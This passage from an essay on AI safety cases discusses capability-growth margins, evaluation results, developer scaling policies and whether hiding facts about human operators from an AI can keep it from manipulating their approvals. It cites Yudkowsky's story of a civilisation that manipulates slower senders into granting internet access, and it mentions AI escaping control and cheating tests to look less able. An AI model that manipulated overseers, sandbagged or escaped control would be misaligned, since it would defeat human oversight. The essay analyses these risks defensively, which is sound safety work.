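| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The last is at least 24 times the first, so a single scoring decision could use up the whole 23-fold margin. METR still judged the model to be below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that it wasn't far ahead of other models. This judgment seems reasonable, but it relies on the trend being smooth, so it can't also be evidence that the trend is smooth.

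AISI's estimates of growth in cyber ability soon went out of date. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, and both models had nearly reached the limit of what its tests could measure. Ability also improved without a new model when a later checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview completed a practice network that no model had completed before.

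AISI then built harder networks. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that those two OpenAI models had solved the hardest network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. AISI spent five months preparing the test, and it was solved the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The UK's AI minister said no model was originally expected to pass until the following year, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*.

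Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists caveats to this result. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI thinks a larger budget or better software around the models could have improved their results.

A pass rate that goes from 0% to 100% doesn't prove that the underlying ability jumped. For example, a runner who gets steadily faster goes from never beating a fixed time to always beating it. But designers who looked only at the pass rate would see 0% until the AI was almost able to pass, so they should prefer tests that give partial credit.

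ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, does give graded scores, and they rose quickly too. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best model scored 0.5% around the time of its release in March 2026, and another scored 30% in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. These percentages are a poor guide to how fast ability is growing, because a score of 62.7% can't double on a scale that ends at 100%. If they were treated as amounts of ability, ability would have doubled more than once a month, on average, from March to July, and then taken more than a month to double again.

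The same model scored 99.9% with different supporting software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A tester who used only the standard software would have missed much of what the model could do. This benchmark is also closer to the engineering AI's situation than the cyber tests are, because it measures how efficiently a system learns new rules by interacting with something unfamiliar. However, its puzzles are deterministic, unlike operators.

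Capability growth may be accelerating. After studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that much of the increase probably came from using AI in research. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

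Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own caveats that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that the earlier rate may have been unusually slow. If a four-month doubling time fell to two months, the required margin would rise from 23 to 64. But simply halving the current doubling time would be wrong, because recent doubling times already include some of the acceleration.

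However, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does far worse on real work inside OpenAI and Google than benchmark trends suggest. From June to October, the length of tasks in OpenAI's own work that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Progress also differs between subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed an older rival in software engineering. The engineering AI's understanding of people might likewise improve more slowly than its turbine design.

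METR's newest update suggests the same for tasks that need judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had models design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they kept improving on tasks with answers that software can check.

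This is only partly reassuring for the engineering AI. Understanding people in general may well be a matter of judgement, but predicting whether operator 12 will approve a design is not. Operator 12 gives the answer within a day, and developers could train an AI on thousands of such answers.

### What margins have developers used?

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic aimed for a margin of six times the effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. It committed to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

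Growth between tests could use up a factor of 4 of the margin, which left a factor of 1.5 for everything else. Davidson and colleagues measured elicitation gains in a similar unit and found cheap methods that gave a factor of more than 9. This comparison overstates the problem a little, because their gains were often limited to a few benchmarks and good testers would use such methods during the test. But a factor of 1.5 leaves little room for a method that the testers missed. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval for checking new elicitation methods from three months to six.

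Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. It also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported at the time. By November, people who had seen a lot of the evidence were unsure whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own thresholds. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

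Outside testing doesn't necessarily settle such questions. In September, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 for its effect on AI research. The capability testing consisted of five tasks over ten business days, and METR said it hadn't set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

METR had compared GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with an earlier model instead of using a numerical buffer. It had already judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from AI systems copying themselves and escaping control. It accepted the new model as such an increment because the model's time horizon was on trend and OpenAI had made no "risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". (*Affordances* are what a system can do in its surroundings, such as use the internet.) This kind of argument no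 longer holds once either condition fails.

OpenAI allowed for uncertainty more openly with GPT-6 Astra. It sorts dangerous abilities into levels, the highest of which is Critical. On 7 August 2026, it said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached that level.

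"Cannot rule out" is a good rule for a safety case because it requires developers to act when a model might have crossed the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has. The rule gave OpenAI 25 days' notice. OpenAI had first treated a model as High, the level below, in February, so its models moved up a level in about seven months. Nobody could have made an inability argument for Astra by that point, and OpenAI used a control measure, restricting access to the model's full cyber abilities.

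### Can any margin last?

Some people think that hiding facts from an increasingly capable AI is hopeless in the long run. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the case with a story. In a world where Einsteins are a thousand times as common as in ours, people notice that stars are changing brightness, one per second. The pattern is a message of about 4.2 million bits. That is only about three times the earlier budget's ceiling for 1,000 operator queries.

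Scientists spend years studying the first picture and conclude that it probably shows objects in a five-dimensional space. More pictures arrive every ten years, and people use them to work out much of the physics of the senders' world. Long afterward, the senders start trying to teach people a word for "rock". By then, people are already guessing at how the senders evolved and how to manipulate them. People eventually persuade the senders to give them internet access, and use it to get nanotechnology built in the senders' world. The whole exchange takes three days for the senders, who live far more slowly.

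Yudkowsky accepts that finite data can reveal only so much, since one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But he thinks people hear "bounded" and assume the bound is low, when a supernova's power output is also bounded. Neither Einstein nor the civilisation in the story comes close to the limit, so an AI could draw far more from the same evidence than they did.

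Christiano raised a related worry in 2021, when he considered hiding facts about people from an AI so that it couldn't cheat by predicting what they would say. This reminded him of *security through obscurity*, which means relying on attackers not to find out how a system works. The hidden facts stay the same while the AI that might discover them keeps improving. Christiano thought that a moderate leak might be fine, and that hiding information did defeat some of his arguments for why the problem was hard. He still preferred methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of people.

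A password is a hidden fact too, but its owner can choose it at random and change it. Nobody can change human nature, and an AI could derive some of it from general principles. Facts about particular operators are more like passwords, because the plant could assign designs to reviewers at random and rotate the staff, so that anything the AI learned about one reviewer's habits would soon be useless. This would be another control measure, but it would reduce how much the designers had to prove about the AI's ignorance.

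Defenders of an inability argument can reply that the facts only have to stay hidden from a given system with limited evidence and computing power that runs for six months. The people in the story have half a billion years. They also already know a lot about minds, because they have their own and a science of how minds evolve. A restricted system would have no such example to reason from. If two theories of psychology predict the evidence equally well, even a very clever reader can choose between them only by guessing which is more plausible.

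When evidence is scarce enough, this reply is clearly right. An AI whose designers erase its memory after every 20 decisions can't be sure which report style the operator prefers, however intelligent it is. Yudkowsky's limit implies the same. But in most realistic settings the AI gets much more evidence than that, so the designers have to rely on limits to its computing power, time and intelligence, which change as AI improves.

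The objection assumes that developers will keep deploying more capable systems and that the evidence those systems receive contains enough about people to matter. The reply assumes that the designers know what evidence the AI gets, that nobody changes the AI without telling them, and that it can't do much better in deployment than it did in tests. The last assumption is the hardest to defend because better elicitation has often raised test scores.

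The objection is stronger for a series of improving systems. If ability doubles every four months, doubling the margin makes it last only four months longer. A thousandfold margin, on top of what elicitation and measurement error require, would last about 40 months, and a millionfold margin about 80. If growth continues at that rate, ability will eventually exceed any finite margin. A finite margin could be enough for one frozen system with a fixed retirement date.

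### What should void the claim?

The designers should decide in advance which events end the claim, because they will be under pressure to keep the AI running once one of them happens. For the engineering AI, the list should include at least these:

- *New weights.* Someone trains the AI further, even to fix an unrelated fault, or replaces it with a later checkpoint.
- *New tools or resources.* Operators give the AI new software, another source of data or a larger computing budget. Connecting it to a chatbot would be especially serious, because the chatbot knows a great deal about people and could simply tell it.
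- *More evidence about people.* The AI keeps its memory for longer than planned, sees more decisions or starts to receive written comments.
- *A leak.* Auditors find human material in the training data that the safety case said wasn't there.
- *A better score.* Anyone gets the AI, or a close relative of it, to predict people better than the designers allowed for.
- *An invalid test.* Testers discover that the AI cheated, or that a fault in the test made it look less able than it was.
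- *Faster growth.* New measurements show that similar systems are improving faster than the designers assumed.
- *A lower threshold.* The plant removes another check on designs, or someone finds a way to cause the accident with less knowledge of people.
- *A missed test.* The six months run out before anyone has tested the AI again.

The plant can enforce some of these conditions automatically, for example by shutting the AI down when the test date passes. Conditions about better elicitation and faster growth are harder to enforce, because the evidence may come from another company, which may not publish it. A short expiry date gives some protection against developments that the designers never hear about. Help Net Security reports that, after AISI's December results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably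 out of date. By that standard, six months is not unusually soon for a safety case to expire.
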